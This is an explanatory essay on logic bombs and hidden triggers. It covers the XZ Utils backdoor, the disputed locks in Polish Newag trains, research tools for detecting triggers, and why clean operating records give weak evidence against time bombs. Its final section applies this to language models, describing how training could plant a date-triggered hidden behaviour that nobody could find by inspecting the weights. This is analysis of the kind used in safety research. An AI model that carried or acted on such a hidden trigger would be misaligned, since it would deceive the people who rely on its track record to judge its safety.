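The hidden code caused the extra half-second delay as it prepared itself, so the delay appeared during ordinary use of SSH, even when no attacker used the backdoor. Finding it took someone who measured closely and had a reason to care about a delay that most people would attribute to the network. The backdoor's author could also have avoided this clue by writing faster code. Version 5.6.1 already included changes that seem to have been meant to stop the error messages.

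A user who had relied on XZ Utils for ten years had accurate evidence about the earlier versions. The volunteer who had worked with Jia Tan for two years had seen good contributions, as Omega had during Lloyd's eleven years there. But Jia Tan's good work was probably part of the plan from the start.

### The trains that would not start

Engineers say they found dormant code in passenger trains in Poland, and the manufacturer, Newag, denies putting it there. Newag delivered eleven Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway, in 2017. In 2021 the railway invited bids for a major overhaul, and an independent workshop called SPS won the work over Newag.

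SPS finished work on the first trains but could not get them to move, although no fault showed on them. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023), the railway charged SPS penalties that reached 2 million zloty (about €462,000). The railway concluded that SPS lacked the skill to work on modern trains and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an extra fee and found that they worked.

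SPS then hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security specialists, who copied the software from the trains' control computers and reverse-engineered it. According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, a critical article first published by the Polish news site OKO.press, they reported that the code locked a train under certain conditions. These included standing still for more than 21 days and being located by satellite within particular areas that contained independent workshops. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* also describes a check for replacement parts whose serial numbers the manufacturer had not approved.

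A train in daily service rarely stands still for three weeks, but it does during an overhaul, for which the contract with SPS allowed 60 working days. If Dragon Sector is right, the trains could have run for years without meeting the condition, and would then have met it at their first major overhaul by someone other than Newag. The fault would also have seemed to be the workshop's doing, because it appeared while the workshop had the train.

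One train, numbered 31WE-015, had a lock that disabled it from 21 to 30 November and again from 21 to 31 December. An independent workshop had planned to service the train in November 2021. The pattern would make sense if the programmer meant to disable the train permanently from 21 November 2021 but mistakenly checked the day and month separately, requiring a day of at least 21 and a month of at least 11. On 1 December the month meets its condition but the day does not, so the train works again.

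Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by altering stored settings rather than the software, because new software would have needed official approval before the trains could run. This did not work on 31WE-015, whose lock depends on the date, so they left it as it was.

### Newag's denial and the lawsuits

Newag's white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025) rejects all of this. Newag writes that it has never built in anything to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. It says it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns would hurt its reputation. It also says that the railway never bought a licence for the control software and that SPS never asked for one. In its view, the faults could have resulted from unauthorised people interfering with systems they did not understand.

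The argument about motive is weaker than it looks, since Newag had wanted this particular contract. The timing also counts against Newag's suggestion that the interference caused the faults, since SPS brought in Dragon Sector because the trains already would not start. SPS could still have done something to the trains earlier, but it would be a strange coincidence if that had produced locks tied to the locations of several independent workshops, on trains belonging to different railways. According to Woźniak, Poland's national computer emergency team considered Dragon Sector's conclusions credible.

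Newag's accounts of the software are also hard to reconcile. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function, and passed on a theory that the hackers had changed the software and made the trains "go crazy". But in its lawsuit, Newag states that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. That contradicts the theory its spokesman passed on, though it is not an admission that the locks exist or that Newag wrote them.

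Newag had a legal reason for the new position. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (turn it back into something close to source code) to correct errors. Newag argues that Dragon Sector had no right to decompile anything because it changed only a stored setting and corrected no error. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which setting to change without first reading the code.

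Newag brought the copyright suit in Warsaw against SPS and the members of Dragon Sector, and the first hearing took place on 28 August 2024. The judge refused Newag's request to hold the trial in private. Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that the suit also alleged defamation. Newag says that in 2022 the Polish competition office declined to open a case against it and treated the matter as a private dispute.

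About two years after the story broke, Techdirt reported that Newag had two suits under way. One sought $1.7 million for copyright violations and unfair competition, and the other sought $1.36 million for unfair competition and damage to its reputation. The copyright claim depends on whether Dragon Sector was allowed to read the software, so a court could decide it without ruling on who wrote the locks.

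## Experiments in finding hidden triggers before they fire

Greg Olson's clock test at Omega started from a date in the recovered code. Someone checking a program that nobody suspects has no such hint. Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists have built tools that look for triggers without any hint, and have tested them mostly on worms and phone apps, because samples of those are much easier to get than samples of insiders' logic bombs.

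### Running the program under a changed clock

The simplest test is to run a suspect program on a spare computer and speed up the clock. If the clock advances one year every hour and the tester keeps restarting the greeting program, the birthday message will appear after about two and three-quarter hours.

*Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) explains why running a computer's clock forward can fail to expose a hidden trigger. The Kama Sutra worm deletes files on the third of every month, but it checks the date only 30 minutes after it infects a computer or the computer restarts. If a tester infects a machine on 1 January and runs the clock through the year without restarting it, the worm checks the date only on 1 January and deletes nothing. Another worm, Sober.X, gets the time from servers on the internet, so changing the computer's clock has no effect on it.

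Their own method changes the speed of the clock only slightly and looks for date checks instead of waiting for the payload. They run the program on a simulated computer whose clock runs up to 35% fast or slow, and note which values in its memory change faster or slower to match. They label those values as the time, follow them wherever the program copies them, and record each comparison with another number. If they ran the greeting program this way in June 2027, it would print "Good morning" as usual, but the record could show that it had compared the date with 1 March 2030, so they would know to try that date.

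Crandall and colleagues tried this on six worms and found date checks in four, but nothing useful in the other two, Kama Sutra and Sober.X. In the Code Red worm, the tool recorded comparisons with the numbers 20 and 28. These matched the worm's known schedule of spreading until the 20th of each month, then attacking the White House's internet address until the 28th. The tool recognised only days of the month, because computers work out months and years in a loop that it could not follow. It might therefore have missed the year 2030 in the greeting program, depending on how that program stored its date.

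The researchers did much of the work by hand and did not measure a false-alarm rate on harmless programs. Harmless date checks did turn up, including several every minute from the on-screen clock. The result also depended on how realistic the simulated computer was. Code Red at first seemed to check the date only once, because the simulated network sent no replies when the worm tried to connect to other machines. Once the researchers added replies, the worm checked the date repeatedly.

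Finding a trigger date early can give defenders time to act. Antivirus analysts worked out months ahead which web addresses Sober.X would check for new instructions in January 2006. They warned the companies that ran those web servers, which could then stop anyone from registering the addresses.

### Solving for the trigger

Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, treat the trigger as an unknown in an equation. Their tool, MineSweeper, would handle the greeting program in four steps:

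1. The analyst tells MineSweeper that the clock may be a trigger.
2. MineSweeper runs the program with an unknown date, *d*. At the "if", it notes that the program can go two ways, one when *d* is 1 March 2030 or later and the other when *d* is earlier.
3. A solver, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, confirms that both are possible and supplies a date for each.
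4. MineSweeper runs the program again with those dates. With 1 March 2030, the birthday message appears.

MineSweeper helps most when the trigger is narrow. Brumley and colleagues give the example of a worm that attacks at 10:06 on 9 November. That is one of the 525,600 minutes in a year, so a tester who tried times at random would almost certainly miss it. MineSweeper only has to get through four "if" statements, which check the month, day, hour and minute.

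MineSweeper found all the known triggers in four real programs: two e-mail worms, a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and a commercial program that records what people type. Each analysis took between 2 and 28 minutes. But the sample was small and favorable, since the triggers were already known, and for one program the researchers had to supply a description of what a standard text-matching routine does.

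The MineSweeper experiments included no harmless programs, and it is not clear what a false alarm would be for this tool, because it reports what a program does under each condition and a person has to decide whether the program ought to do it. A large program also has far more possible routes than any tool can try. When the solver takes too long over one of them, MineSweeper skips that route, which may be the one containing the payload.

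### Reading the code for suspicious conditions

Other tools read the code without running it. TriggerScope, which Fratantonio and colleagues built for Android apps, looks for a very specific condition that guards a sensitive action. If the greeting program were an app, TriggerScope would first work out that one of its values is the current date. It would then find the "if" that compares this value with a fixed date and mark that condition as suspicious. Finally, it would check what the program does when the condition is true, and raise an alarm if that includes any operation from a list of sensitive ones, such as sending data over the internet.

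Fratantonio and colleagues ran TriggerScope on apps from Google's app store and completed the analysis of 9,313. Of these, 1,386 contained a condition involving the time, a place or a text message. In 462 of them the condition was suspicious, and in 117 it also controlled whether a sensitive action ran. Final filtering reduced these to 35 apps, a false-alarm rate of 0.38%. TriggerScope also flagged all 14 malicious apps in the test. Kirin, an older tool that classifies apps by the permissions they request, missed eight of them.

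Some of the 35 alarms were useful. One flagged an app that sent the phone's location in reply to any text message containing certain words, though the researchers still counted it as a false alarm. Others flagged harmless apps, such as one that welcomed people to Yamagata railway station in Japan when they arrived.

Finding 14 out of 14 doesn't establish that the tool catches every logic bomb, since a tool that catches only 81% would still find all 14 about one time in twenty. Also, a team wrote eleven of the 14 apps for a research programme, so those eleven didn't come from real attacks.

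TriggerScope's low false-alarm rate was hard to repeat. The tool is not public, so for *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, Samhi and Bartel (2021) wrote their own version, TSOpen, from the published description. The original list of harmless apps had been lost, so they chose 11,338 others in the same way. TSOpen flagged 3,099 of them, or 27%, but it failed to finish analyzing more than a third of the apps. It flagged 42% of those it did finish, which is the fairer figure to compare with TriggerScope's 0.38%.

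Much depends on the list of sensitive operations. TSOpen's list had 12,755 entries, and the one behind the largest share of alarms, after the researchers had set aside common shared code, was the ordinary command for putting text on the screen. TSOpen would probably have flagged the birthday message. To get close to TriggerScope's false-alarm rate, Samhi and Bartel had to delete more than 90% of the list at random. TSOpen then missed between 70% and 95% of malicious apps, compared with 46% when it used the full list. (Some of those apps may have contained no logic bomb, so the share of logic bombs it missed could be lower.)

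TSOpen did find the same triggers as TriggerScope in the three malicious apps that the original team shared, and that team saw no significant problem with TSOpen's design. The gap in false alarms may come from a detail that the TriggerScope paper left out, in which case the paper's false-alarm result is not much use to anyone else who wants to build the tool.

False alarms matter so much because logic bombs are rare. Suppose an app store has a million apps, 100 of which contain a logic bomb. A false-alarm rate of 0.38% produces about 3,800 false alarms, or 38 for each logic bomb, and someone has to examine every one. A rate of 27% produces about 270,000. The tool is more useful for a single app that someone already suspects. When Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, TSOpen's output led them to the malicious code in less than two minutes on average.

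### Looking for unusual conditions

Difuzer, by Samhi and colleagues, is designed to reduce the false alarms by learning what ordinary conditions look like. It labels sensitive information, such as the phone's model or location, and follows it through the code to any "if" statement that depends on it. It then describes each condition by nine features, including how many sensitive operations the condition guards and how much the program's behaviour differs between "true" and "false". The researchers trained Difuzer on 10,000 conditions from harmless apps, and it flags conditions that look different from these.

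In the greeting program, both branches of the "if" print a short message and neither does anything sensitive, so Difuzer would probably treat the condition as ordinary even if it had labelled the date.

Samhi and colleagues ran Difuzer on 10,000 apps that antivirus programs had already identified as malicious. It flagged code written by the app's own developers in 259 of them. The researchers examined 102 of these apps by hand and confirmed logic bombs in 30, or about three in ten. A security analyst could manage that much checking, but the share of flagged apps with logic bombs would be much lower in an ordinary app store, where far fewer apps are malicious.

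Their copy of TriggerScope found only two of the 30 logic bombs. The comparison favours Difuzer, because it used only apps that Difuzer had already flagged, so TriggerScope could not find any logic bombs that Difuzer had missed. TriggerScope also looks only for conditions involving time, location and text messages, while many of the conditions Difuzer flagged depended on other things, such as the phone's model.

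### Treating unused logic as suspect

MITRE advises inspecting every line of code that a test run misses. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) tried a similar idea on computer chips in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*. Designers run thousands of tests on a simulated version of a chip before a factory makes it. The researchers' tool identified circuits that had no effect on the results of any test, on the theory that a malicious circuit would be among them.

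Many of these circuits are harmless, as are many unused lines of software, so the tool replaced each one with an alarm instead of deleting it. If the chip needed the missing circuit, the alarm passed the job to software that did the same work more slowly. In the greeting program, the equivalent would be to replace the birthday message, which never appears in a test run in 2027, with a call to a trusted routine. The tool blocked every attack the researchers tried, with little loss of speed.

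A year later, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011), two of whom had worked on the original, replied with *Defeating UCI*, named after the technique's initials. They searched systematically through a large class of small circuits, found malicious ones that passed the design tests without the tool flagging them, and used one to build a working backdoor into a processor. The first experiment had tested the method against attacks designed without it in mind, and the second shows that such a test is weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who knows it.

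### What no tool can settle

Part of the difficulty is that no tool can find every trigger in every program, as Brumley and colleagues point out. Suppose the greeting program starts a long calculation and prints the birthday message only if the calculation finishes. To determine whether the message will ever be printed, a tool has to determine whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

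A tool can still get the right answer for many programs, including the greeting program in its original form, but the proof means that it will sometimes have to miss a trigger, raise a false alarm or give up. People who write malicious code can also hide triggers from analysis, so a hit rate measured on old samples may not hold for new ones.

Reading the source code can also miss a hidden trigger, as Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. If the greeting program's source code contained only "Good morning", a compiler that someone had tampered with could add the birthday check during translation. A colleague who read every line of the source would find nothing, and the message would still appear in 2030.

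The colleague might then read the compiler's source code as well. But a compiler is also a program, translated by an earlier compiler. Thompson showed that a tampered compiler could detect when it was translating a new version of itself and add the same tampering again, so the compiler's source code could be clean too. The SolarWinds intruders achieved something similar by simpler means.

David Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes a way to check whether a compiler matches its source code. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler matches its source, this should produce a bit-for-bit copy of it. The check works as long as nobody has tampered with the second compiler in the same way. Somebody still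 has to read the source code, because the check doesn't detect malicious code written there. The alternative is to examine the machine code directly, which very few people can do well.

### Tests in 2026

Recent tools aim to reduce the amount of code a person has to read. LILY, described in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), checks each new version of a program for backdoors before users receive it, the stage at which the attacks on SolarWinds and the WordPress plug-ins went unnoticed. Consecutive versions of the test programs differed by about 1,600 to more than two million lines. LILY's reports averaged between one and twelve lines, and each included code that revealed the backdoor.

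AI systems based on language models can now read machine code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, February 2026) presents BinaryAudit, a test of whether they can find backdoors in it. The team, which included Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector, the group that analysed the Polish trains, planted backdoors in several open-source programs, such as web servers, and compiled them. Each AI model received the machine code without the source, along with free tools for analysing it, and had to say whether there was a backdoor and, in most tasks, exactly where.

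The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. Grabowski and colleagues had not tried hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily. But they were surprised that the models found any, because a year earlier models could not reliably use the analysis tools.

False alarms were a bigger problem. On clean programs, the models reported a nonexistent backdoor or other problem 28% of the time. The researchers think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001%. Later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* show large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49% of the backdoors, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 found 46% and raised no false alarms. But the test has only 33 tasks. Even if all of them had used clean programs, a model with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9% would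 have had a one-in-twenty chance of raising none.

These scores are better evidence about backdoors than about time bombs. The task list in Harbor's *binary-audit* includes time bombs planted in a web server called Caddy, but Grabowski and colleagues left out programs written in Caddy's language because the free tools could not handle them. The newest models in Quesma's ranking date from early 2026, so current models may well do better. In August 2026, however, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* reported that AI agents were good at finding security problems in source code but still struggled with compiled programs. That study tested the analysis of machine code in general, not the search for planted backdoors.

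In one BinaryAudit task, the researchers altered a web server so that it would run any command hidden in a particular part of a visitor's request. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that one of the server's components could run commands, traced this ability to a function supposedly meant for debugging, and identified the backdoor within five minutes.

In the other, they added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to the computers on a network. The lines ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it ran commands. Without checking where the command came from, it concluded that this was probably normal, because dnsmasq has a legitimate feature that runs scripts, and searched elsewhere.

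## What a clean operating history can and cannot show

Someone who can neither read a program's code nor test it thoroughly can still look at how it has run. A long clean record is good evidence against ordinary faults, and the strength of that evidence can be estimated with a short calculation. The calculation depends on assumptions that hold for many accidental faults but not for most logic bombs.

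### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails with the same small probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others, like separate rolls of a die. The chance of one clean use is 1 − *p*. The chance of *n* clean uses in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate *p* is 1%, the chance of 100 clean uses in a row is 37%, but the chance of 300 is only 5%. A run of 300 clean uses therefore rules out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n* after *n* clean uses, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

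*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives figures for safety systems. To show that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, an engineer needs 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%. Testers can reach those numbers for some systems. Ladkin (2016), in a talk with the same title, gives the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A plant needs this software less than once a year, but testers can simulate thousands of emergencies.

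Ladkin also asks the audience to imagine riding in a mine-shaft lift. In one version, the lift's safety software has run for fifteen years without failing. In the other, engineers have just rewritten all of it, with perfect documentation, and this is its first trip. Most people would rightly choose the old software. Fifteen years without a failure put its chance of failing below about one in 1,800 per day, with 95% confidence. The new software has no record, and new programs usually contain bugs.

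The rule of three holds only under certain conditions:

- Each use is independent of the others and has the same chance of failure.
- Nobody has changed the system.
- The future operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs and conditions the system meets in use, is like the past one.
- Somebody notices every failure.

### How long a test would have to run

Even when all the conditions hold, demonstrating very high reliability takes an impractical amount of evidence. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the sort of target designers set for aircraft controls. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect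 to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing bugs during the test doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli took published data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. They extended the trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and take longer to find. A time bomb is an extreme case because it causes no failures before its set date, so no failure can prompt a repair before then.

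Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability that someone assigns before seeing the evidence, and uses the evidence to update it. Littlewood and Strigini first tried a prior meant to represent complete ignorance of the failure rate. If a program has then run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

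*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run cleanly for one year has a 50% chance of a second clean year and a 9% chance of ten more. The method behind these estimates also gives the same upper bound on the failure rate as the rule of three, so the discouraging result does not depend on whether one uses Bayesian or frequentist statistics.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that assuming complete ignorance is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how a program was made. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of running for a million. In one of their examples, the person had to start with a probability of 46%, which the test raised only to 50%.

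Later researchers looked for better ways to combine an operating record with other evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood mention Kristiansen (2005), who calculated how many clean tests an assessor needs given different prior beliefs, and a 2013 method that combines a clean history with evidence that the program has no faults. The 2013 method is useful because a program without faults never fails, however long it runs. An assessor who is 90% sure that a program has no faults can be at least 90% sure that it will run cleanly for the next thousand years, which no feasible test could establish. But most of that confidence has to come from something other than the record, such as a proof or a careful reading of the code.

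### "Proven in use"

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to the most demanding, SIL 4. Companies often want to use old software that has worked well but wasn't developed to the standard. The standard lets them argue that such software is "proven in use".

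The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements for a proven-in-use claim "very demanding". At a minimum, a company must record how many hours the device has run, distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones, keep a history of software revisions and show that the old application is clearly comparable with the new one. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, sets out the arithmetic in an annex (IEC, 2000). The annex allows a company to add up hours from several sites only if the software version is identical, the operational profile is similar and an effective system exists for reporting failures.

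IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a later specification for reused software, limits the argument from operating history to safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2. At SIL 2, a continuously running function must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failure per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes three million failure-free hours, or about 342 years for a single copy. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, an e-mail discussion among safety engineers, one participant reports that most people think it implausible that companies will have enough good data even for SIL 2.

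Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. This is more than three times what the rule of three requires at that level, but they still don't accept the logs as sufficient evidence. An operating system's behavior can depend on everything that has happened since it started, including the order and timing of events. Hardly any two runs are the same, so even 100 million hours cover only a tiny part of what could happen. The annex recommends its method particularly for operating systems, in a sentence that Ladkin calls "woefully misleading".

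The 2016 specification warns that hidden internal states can change what software does even when the inputs are identical, and that a proven-in-use argument may be difficult to make when one input is a clock signal. These warnings come close to describing a time bomb, but they also apply to software with no malicious code. For example, a program that mishandles leap years can run correctly for almost four years before the error appears.

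### What a trigger does to the assumptions

By the evening of 28 February 2030, the greeting program has printed "Good morning" on 1,004 consecutive days. The rule of three puts the chance of any other result below 0.3% per day. The next morning, the program wishes Sam a happy birthday. The arithmetic was correct, but the rule applies only when the chance is the same every day, and the chance of a birthday message was zero for 1,004 days and then 100%.

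Butler and Finelli set aside, in a footnote, the possibility that the chance of failure varies with time. They write that testers would then have to examine the system separately at each point in time that matters, which makes an already impractical test worse. For a time bomb, that means trying every date. Software clocks are easy to change, so this part of the problem is often more manageable than Butler and Finelli suggest.

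Dates also complicate the requirement that future use resemble past use. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the clock times in a log never recur, so, taken literally, no past record matches any future use. They propose replacing clock times with relative ones, such as "two seconds after the previous signal". This is reasonable for most software, which responds to intervals rather than the calendar. But it removes the dates, which a time bomb depends on, so 28 February and 1 March look the same in the record.

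Other kinds of trigger break the same assumption. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a control program that stops doing its normal job when a special combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records leave out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant to ordinary use. If the combination occurs by accident in a customer's plant, the program fails, even though the plant's inputs otherwise match those from earlier use. Ladkin and Littlewood add that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the program out of action almost continually.

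Another message in the *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* discussion goes further, arguing that if the environment never exercises a fatal flaw, one hour of running is as good evidence as a thousand. This is true of that flaw but not in general, because a thousand hours will usually expose many other faults that one hour would miss, and few real environments stay exactly the same for that long.

The other two assumptions fail in some of the cases already described. The WordPress plug-ins had a good record until their new owner changed the code. At Medco the trigger date passed without visible damage, and in the lotteries the payload ran in front of an audience but no one recognised it.

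One kind of logic bomb does satisfy the assumptions. If the hidden code draws a random number every day and attacks when a certain number comes up, it behaves like a random fault, and a clean record is as much evidence against it as against a fault that is equally likely to occur each day.

### One clean year and three hidden problems

How much a clean operating history shows depends on the trigger, as an example with three possible problems in a program illustrates. Each problem is considered separately and has a prior probability of 1%. The first is a random fault with a 1% chance of causing a failure each day. The second is a time bomb set to go off in a month its author picked at random from the next 60. The third is a bomb that goes off if the company dismisses a certain employee. The program then runs for a year without trouble, and the employee keeps the job.

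Let *q* be the probability that a program with the problem would still have had a clean year. A program without it has a clean year for certain. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that the problem is there:

0.01*q* / (0.01*q* + 0.99).

A program with the random fault must run for 365 days without failing, so *q* is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. For the time bomb, 48 of the 60 possible trigger months are still to come, so *q* is 80%. A bomb triggered by a dismissal cannot go off without one, so *q* is 100%.

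| Hidden problem | Probability that it exists, at the start | After a clean year | Chance that it strikes in the next month, at the start | After a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | 1% | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.007% |
| Time bomb | 1% | 0.8% | 0.017% | 0.017% |
| Bomb waiting for a dismissal | 1% | 1% | 1% of the chance of a dismissal | The same |

The clean year almost rules out the random fault. It lowers the probability that the time bomb exists by a fifth, but the chance that the bomb goes off next month stays the same, because the number of months in which it could still go off has also fallen by a fifth, from 60 to 48. After four clean years, the probability that the bomb exists is down to 0.2%, but the chance that it goes off in the following month is still 0.017%.

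A company that tries out a new program for a year before relying on it therefore cuts the next month's risk from the random fault almost fortyfold, but gets no such reduction in the risk from the time bomb.

The example overstates what a clean record shows in one respect, because it assumes that the author picked the month at random. An author who wants to be long gone before the bomb goes off might instead rule out the first year, as the publisher of the NuGet packages seems to have done by choosing dates in 2027 and 2028. In that case *q* is 100% for the first year, and a clean record over that year leaves the probability of a bomb at 1%.

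### Four thousand servers with one trigger

Large organisations can collect experience much faster by running many copies. Makwana's bomb at Fannie Mae was set to destroy the data on about 4,000 servers after 99 days. If nobody had found it, by the evening of 30 January 2009 the company would have had 99 days without a failure on 4,000 servers, or 396,000 server-days. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about eight failures per million server-days, which is at most about one failed server a month across the company, yet the bomb would have destroyed the data on all of them the next day.

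The 4,000 servers add so little because they would have followed the same date. If each server fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them get through a day is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁰, and every extra server makes a clean day more impressive. But if one date sets off every server, then a clean day on one guarantees a clean day on the rest. The other 3,999 results were certain in advance. The company has 99 observations, one for each date, and none of them is for 31 January. (The planted code was in fact on a single development server and would have spread on the day, so the other servers' records were weaker evidence still.)

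At UBS, more than 1,000 computers each held a copy of the same logic bomb for about nine weeks, giving at least 63,000 computer-days without a failure. Treating those days as independent would suggest at most about one failure every three weeks across all the computers. Instead, they all began deleting their files in the same minute.

The IEC's annex lets companies combine operating hours from different sites only if the software is identical. This is sensible for random faults, because the hours would otherwise describe different programs. But if the software contains a logic bomb, the rule guarantees that every site has the same hidden code. The same document also warns that a design fault in identical components can defeat a backup system, because all the components fail together. Ladkin cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of this in software. One input had values outside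 the range seen before, and the same error occurred on all the redundant channels.

Even programs that different people write can fail together. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Butler and Finelli also show that testing can easily miss such a link. If three versions each fail about once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably include no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

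Extra copies are more useful if they run under different conditions. If Fannie Mae had run its morning script on 4,000 isolated machines, with each clock set one day later than the last, it would have covered nearly eleven years of dates in a single day. Those dates would have included 31 January 2009, and the bomb would have gone off on many of the machines.

### Records that would count for more

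A clean record is evidence against a logic bomb to the extent that the trigger condition came true while somebody was watching. Both parts can go into the calculation. If *k* is the probability that the trigger would have occurred during the record, and *w* is the probability that someone would then have noticed the result, a program with a bomb has a clean-looking record with probability

*q* = 1 − *kw*.

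In the example of the time bomb, one year covers a fifth of the possible months. If any explosion would be obvious, *q* is 80%, as before. If the payload is subtle and people would notice it only half the time, *q* rises to 90%, and a clean year lowers the probability of a bomb only from 1% to 0.9%. Testers could instead move the clock on an isolated copy through all 60 months, which might take an afternoon. The test could miss a bomb that ignores the computer's clock or contains an error like Lin's, so suppose it would expose nine bombs out of ten. A clean result would then lower the probability from 1% to 0.1%, whereas four years of clean running would lower it only to 0.2%, even if any explosion would be obvious.

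This test would not change the probability that the software contains a bomb that waits for a dismissal. To check for one, the company could take a copy of the system and close the account of each person able to change the software, one at a time. A real departure also tests for such a bomb, but only if the company does to the account what the bomb's author expected. That apparently had not happened in the case DTEX described.

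Most operating records don't include the details of events that could trigger a logic bomb. A report that a system was available 99.99% of the time doesn't show which accounts closed that year, whether anyone restarted the machine on the last day of a month, or whether an outside firm did the maintenance. With a log of such events, the company could at least list the possible triggers that had already occurred without causing harm.

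A record of the conditions a program has run under cannot include conditions that nobody thought of. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on satellite positioning and assured the assessors that there was none. Instead of accepting this assurance, the assessors jammed the satellite signal, and the program soon stopped working properly. Nobody had planted the dependence, and no amount of ordinary running with a good signal would have revealed it.

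### If logic bombs are rare

A sensible objection is that most programs contain no logic bomb, and a company that treated every clean record as worthless would never install anything. If only one program in 100,000 contained a logic bomb, the company could be 99.999% sure that its new program did not, and could reasonably install it.

But it could have been 99.999% sure on the first day. For the time bomb, which could go off in any of 60 months, a clean year raises that figure only to 99.9992%. As with Littlewood and Strigini's million-hour system, almost all the confidence comes from the prior rather than the operating record.

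The distinction matters when someone disputes the prior. Suppose a bomb would cost the company $10 million, roughly what Omega lost. If the probability of a bomb is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $100, and a search is hardly worth an hour's work. If the probability is 1%, the expected loss is $100,000, and a search is well worth its cost. A clean year reduces either figure by a fifth, but it barely helps the company decide which probability is right, because a clean year is very likely under both.

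A company cannot look up the probability that a program it buys contains a logic bomb, since nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. Its own experience is usually too limited to settle the question. Littlewood and Strigini give (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the probability that a development method will succeed next time if it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, starting from ignorance. A company that has bought 50 programs and found no bombs could therefore claim a probability of 51/52, or about 98%, that the next program has none, and even that assumes it would have found any bomb in the first 50.

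A better estimate requires facts about the particular program, such as who could change it, who reviewed the changes and whether any of those people had a grievance. At Fannie Mae, the morning script's results looked normal both before and after the change, but Makwana's continued access after his dismissal was a reason to open the script.

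## Whether the precedent carries over to AI systems

Developers of AI models also cite trouble-free use as evidence of safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* in February 2026. The report argues that the company's most capable model at the time was unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals, partly because people had used earlier models widely without seeing signs of any. The history of logic bombs is a reason to doubt such arguments only if an AI model can fail in the same way as a program with hidden code.

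Programmers write an ordinary program line by line, but a language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model's output resembles the examples its developers supply. To make a model behave like the greeting program, someone would train it on conversations that state a date, with "Good morning" as the answer for dates before 1 March 2030 and "Happy birthday, Sam" from then on. The finished model might follow this rule perfectly, but nobody could find an "if" or a date by reading its weights. A condition like this, which makes a trained model depart from its usual behaviour, is called a hidden trigger.

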